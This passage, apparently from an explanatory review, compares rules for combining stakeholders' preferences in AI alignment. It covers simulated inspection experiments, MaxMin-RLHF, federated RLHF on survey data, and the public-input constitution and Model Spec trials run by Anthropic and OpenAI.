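A developer can limit the harm of a wrong exclusion by excluding particular demands rather than the people who make them. If the system refuses someone's demand for caste segregation, that person can still have a full say in how it handles medical advice or religious questions. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version of the floor with its reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. The developer would still have to say who decides those challenges.

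## What experiments and public-input trials have shown

Theorems about these rules mostly describe worst cases, so a developer also needs to know how the rules behave on ordinary problems. Few experiments compare several rules directly. In the most direct comparison of threshold and voting rules, Alamdari and colleagues applied six rules to the same simulated inspection service.

### Six rules for inspecting warehouses

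An inspector looks after five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible states. At each step the inspector can visit one warehouse or none. A visit returns a warehouse to normal, while an unvisited warehouse gets one stage worse with a fixed probability between 50% and 80%, so the inspector cannot keep all five safe.

Each stakeholder cares about certain warehouses and loses points whenever one of them has an incident the inspector isn't attending to. Each stakeholder also loses one point for every visit. The penalty for an incident is between 100 and 250, multiplied by a scale drawn at random for each stakeholder. With five stakeholders, the largest possible scale is 20 times the smallest.

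Alamdari and colleagues ran two versions, each on ten random instances. In one, five stakeholders each care about a different warehouse. In the other, ten stakeholders each care about a random selection of warehouses. Normalised scores run from 0 for a stakeholder's worst possible policy to 1 for the best.

The first measure is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For n scores it is

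(sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all ordered pairs) ÷ (2n × sum of the scores)

The index is 0 when everyone has the same score. With five stakeholders, it is 0.2 if one gets nothing and the others share equally, and 0.8 if one gets everything. The second measure is Nash welfare, defined here as the nth root of the product of the n scores. Higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 5 stakeholders | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 10 stakeholders |
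|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian (maximin) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The last four rules use volume ranks. The approval rules set the acceptable rank at 0.8 or 0.9, and max-quantile is the quantile-fair rule.

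The sum and the egalitarian rule do badly because they use raw scores, which give more influence to anyone with larger penalties. Because all the scores are losses, the lowest one usually belongs to a stakeholder with large penalties, so the egalitarian rule has the inspector spend most of the time on that person's warehouses. With ten stakeholders, the egalitarian rule's Gini index is slightly higher than the sum's, though the difference is within the margin of error.

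This test is harsh on those two rules because it applies them to raw scores but judges the results on normalised ones. A developer who wanted to protect the worst-off stakeholder would probably normalise first. Maximin on normalised scores would, by definition, give that stakeholder at least as much as any other rule in the table, but Alamdari and colleagues did not include it. The experiment is good evidence that arbitrary scales can ruin the results of a rule that depends on them, but not that volume ranks work better than ordinary normalisation.

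The approval rules are the closest thing to a quota in the experiment. The 90% version gives more equal results than the 80% version, probably because ties go to the policy with the highest sum, and a lower threshold leaves more to that tiebreaker. But a higher threshold doesn't always help. At 100%, the rule selected a policy that served one stakeholder perfectly and almost no one else.

Some of the differences are too small to mean anything. With ten stakeholders, Borda has the highest Nash welfare, but its lead over the approval rules is less than 0.01, with standard errors between 0.02 and 0.03. Max-quantile's lower Gini index in the same version (0.063 versus 0.103) is more convincing because both standard errors are below 0.01.

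The Gini index and Nash welfare both favor equality, but they can disagree about which policy is best. In the running example, the Gini index favors C (0, against 0.17 for B and 0.28 for A), while Nash welfare favors A (0.53, against 0.50 for C and 0.47 for B). Someone who cares about the total would want a third measure. Alamdari and colleagues report that the utilitarian rule achieved the highest total by almost ignoring one stakeholder.

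The simulated inspector knows every stakeholder's reward function and every probability exactly, which no chatbot developer does. The simulated stakeholders are also honest. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that no reasonable rule of this kind is strategyproof, but they expect manipulation to be difficult if the developer infers rewards from behaviour, because a stakeholder would have to act in a way that led the developer to infer a false reward function that benefits the stakeholder.

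The conflicts may also have been mild. The program that computed the Borda policy relies on the easy case for Borda, in which some policy brings every stakeholder past the steepest point of their rank curve. The experiment provides little evidence about problems where no such compromise exists.

### Early experiments with learned policies

In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained agents to act under moral uncertainty in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. They divided each agent's credence between a utilitarian reward, which counted deaths, and a deontological one, which penalised causing harm.

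"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" tests two ways of combining ethical theories to guide an agent. In Nash voting, each theory has a limited number of votes to use to influence the agent's actions. This method could miss a compromise that was neither theory's favourite. The other method, a form of variance normalisation, could find such compromises, but adding an irrelevant option could change its decision. The environments were tiny and had hand-written rewards, so the work is mainly useful for demonstrating problems predicted in theory.

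In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied the maximin rule to language models with MaxMin-RLHF. The method sorts annotators into groups by their answers, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the reward of the worst-off group. In tests with the older models GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that win rates were on average more than 16% higher than with ordinary RLHF, and more than 33% higher for minority groups.

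The main comparison was between MaxMin-RLHF and a single reward model for everyone. MaxMin-RLHF uses a separate reward model for each group and maximizes the lowest reward across groups. Its improvement could come largely from the separate reward models, in which case averaging their rewards might have done nearly as well.

### Averages, minimums and maximums on survey data

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of the aggregation rule, because they give every group its own reward model and vary how the rewards are combined. Their groups are countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. The data cover 2,554 multiple-choice questions, such as whether Germany has too much, too little or about the right amount of influence in the European Union,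 and show what share of each country's respondents chose each answer.

Srewa and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model, as follows:

1. The model ranks the answers to a question by how likely a typical group is to choose them. In a second task, it gives each answer a probability instead.
2. A small predictor for each country compares the model's output with that country's preferences and returns a reward.
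3. A central server combines the countries' rewards into one number.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model to increase that number.

The approach is federated, so only the rewards reach the server.

In step 3, the server takes the average, lowest or highest reward, or uses an adaptive rule that favours countries the model has served badly. A country with past score h gets a weight proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1). If two countries have past scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the second gets 88% of the weight. The server then computes the logarithm of the average of e^(weight × reward). When the countries' rewards are similar, it uses the plain average instead.

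The table gives the agreement score of the worst-served country on the ranking task. With four answers, a correct first place earns 0.4, a correct second place 0.3, a correct third place 0.2, and a correct fourth place 0.1. Before training on the countries' rewards, the worst-served country's score was 0.41.

| How the server combined rewards | Trained on rank correlation | Trained on the agreement score | Trained on exact matches |
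|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Lowest | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Highest | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Adaptive | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Taking the lowest reward never produced the best result for the worst-served country, and in two of the three columns it produced no improvement. Taking the highest reward came first or tied for first in two columns, even though it would be expected to neglect the countries that are hardest to please.

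One possible reason is that the server takes the minimum separately for each question. Suppose, as in the earlier coin-flip example, that one country gets 1 on the first question and 0 on the second, and another country gets the reverse. Each averages 0.5, but the lowest reward on each question is 0. Training on the lowest reward would therefore favour answers that give both countries 0.3 on both questions, although this would lower both averages. A developer who wants to raise the lowest average has to track each country's average across questions.

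Random variation is another possible reason. Srewa and colleagues report no standard errors, and most of the gaps are a few hundredths. The safest reading is that the choice between these four rules made little difference to the worst-served country.

The paper recommends the adaptive rule, and some of its results support that choice. With training on the agreement score, the adaptive rule had the highest average across countries, at 0.61, against 0.58 for the plain average, 0.54 for the highest reward and 0.53 for the lowest. It also had the highest fairness index, at 0.95 against 0.91 or 0.92 for the other rules. The paper also says the adaptive rule did best for the worst-served country, with a score of 0.61, but its table gives 0.61 as the average across countries. The worst-served country scored 0.45 under the adaptive rule, compared with 0.47 under the plain average.

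The fairness index has the same limitation as the Gini index, since it measures only how similar the countries' rewards are. For each question it is 1 ÷ (1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by their mean. On the probability task, before training on the countries' rewards, the model gave the exact ranking only 23% of the time, but its fairness index for exact matches was 0.97 because it failed about equally in nearly every country.

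Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data may be relatively easy to align across groups, and they suggest testing with sharper conflicts and more open-ended tasks. The model was also predicting what people think, not deciding how to treat them. A chatbot could predict opinion about Germany perfectly and still have no acceptable policy on when to refuse a medical question.

### Reward models and real group rankings

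Nasipuri and colleagues use data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing a contested topic. The data consist of 2,710 small elections, in each of which five identifiable people ranked the same four statements.

For each trial, Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 elections, converted the 2,000 statements into lists of 768 numbers, and fitted linear rewards to the rankings. They then counted how often each reward reversed a unanimous or majority preference among the voters.

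| Training method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous | Majority but not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus a penalty for reversals | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The third method is the second linear program described earlier. The violation rate fell from 17.51% to 1.39%, so about a twelfth of the violations remain. Nasipuri and colleagues describe this as a 16.12% reduction, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. A proportional reduction of 16.12% would leave about five sixths of the violations.

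The Bradley–Terry row also gives some idea of how often the failures that Ge and colleagues proved possible might occur. The reward reversed about 2% of unanimous preferences, but more than 20% of those that only a majority held. Ordinary training therefore seems much better at preserving unanimous preferences than majority ones, at least with a linear reward on these statements. This is unsurprising, because when a preference is unanimous, every voter's data pushes the reward in the same direction.

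The comparison favours the new methods. It counts reversals of the preferences that the linear programs were given as constraints, so it doesn't show how well the rewards would rank statements from new elections. A supporter of the Borda count would also object that overruling a narrow majority is sometimes correct. Nasipuri and colleagues didn't train a language model on any of these rewards, so their effect on a system's replies is unknown.

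### Anthropic's public constitution

Developers have also asked members of the public to help write the rules for their models. In a 2023 trial called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants were chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region.

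Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote similarly. In this trial it found two groups, which agreed on most statements.

The researchers selected statements by group-aware consensus, a score calculated by estimating the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement, then multiplying the estimates. This is the same calculation as Nash welfare, with opinion groups in place of individual hypotheses. Suppose 90% of a group of 800 people and 50% of a group of 200 support one statement, while 70% of both groups support another. The first has more support overall (82% against 70%), but the second has the higher consensus score (0.49 against 0.45).

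A small group has as much influence on the score as a large one. But this doesn't protect people whose views are too rare to form their own group, and the grouping depends on which statements people voted on.

The researchers combined similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two replies. About half the ideas in the resulting public constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic had written. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

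Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age, race and disability.

This result shows that a developer can turn votes into a working constitution without an obvious loss of ability. It can't show how well group-aware consensus works compared with other rules, because that would require two models that both use public statements and differ only in how the researchers selected them. The lower bias might come from the content of a few principles, or from how the researchers phrased them.

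Anthropic kept control of the outcome. The researchers wrote the first statements, moderated the rest and set the cut-off for consensus. The company did not replace Claude's constitution with the public one, but it later added a principle from the trial about respecting disability rights. Anthropic's staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026.

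### OpenAI's revisions to the Model Spec

OpenAI said in February 2025 that it was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, who reviewed both the behaviour of its models and proposed rules. In its collective alignment project that August, participants judged only behaviour. About a third lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

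Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts, with four replies to each. OpenAI generated three of the replies to cover different opinions about the best answer, and took the fourth from GPT-4o, an older model. Participants ranked the replies and explained their rankings. They also scored criteria written by OpenAI and added their own.

The 80% agreement mentioned earlier is between these rankings and those of GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model OpenAI told to apply the Model Spec. That figure is an average, not a quota, and would be the same whether everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or a fifth of participants disagreed with all of them. The second case would be much more serious. OpenAI warns that the ranking model had already learned from data related to human preferences. Some of the agreement may reflect that training more than the text of the Spec.

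The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the automated one, a reasoning model read the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranking model re-ranked the replies under each proposed change, and the researchers kept the changes that increased agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them.

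The human-led method picked up details that the automated one missed, such as participants' concern about an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation. But OpenAI expects the human-led method to work poorly with many participants.

OpenAI doesn't report a minimum level of support that a proposal needed. Selecting changes that increase overall agreement has the same drawbacks as averaging. Suppose everyone agrees with the Spec 70% of the time. A change that raises agreement to 80% for nine tenths of participants and lowers it to 20% for the rest would pass, because the average would rise to 74%.

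OpenAI then reviewed every proposal internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. OpenAI says that changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of authority are less likely to succeed, especially those at the platform level. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary source, OpenAI clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular audiences.

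The reviewers had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political content. Participants judged one reply at a time, and a single tailored message may look harmless even though a system that writes millions of them could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI says its study was not designed to capture such wider effects. A participant could object that the company chose the design and then used its limits as a reason to set the results aside.

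Participants also didn't see the final proposals, so nobody checked whether the wording matched what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges this, and adds that a process with many automated parts may not give its rules enough legitimacy. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not report training a model on the revised text and comparing it with one trained on the original, so it is hard to judge how the changes affect behaviour.

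OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment. OpenAI says the criteria in CoVal, the dataset from the same project, represent the people surveyed and not the company. It also says that different prompts, populations or ways of aggregating would lead to different scores.

Neither company has reported what several rules for combining its participants' answers would have produced. OpenAI has published its data, so other researchers can work out which replies a quota or a proportional veto would select, as Dong and colleagues did with 319 cases from CoVal. To find out whether the choice of rule changes how a deployed system behaves, researchers would have to train a model on each rule's result.
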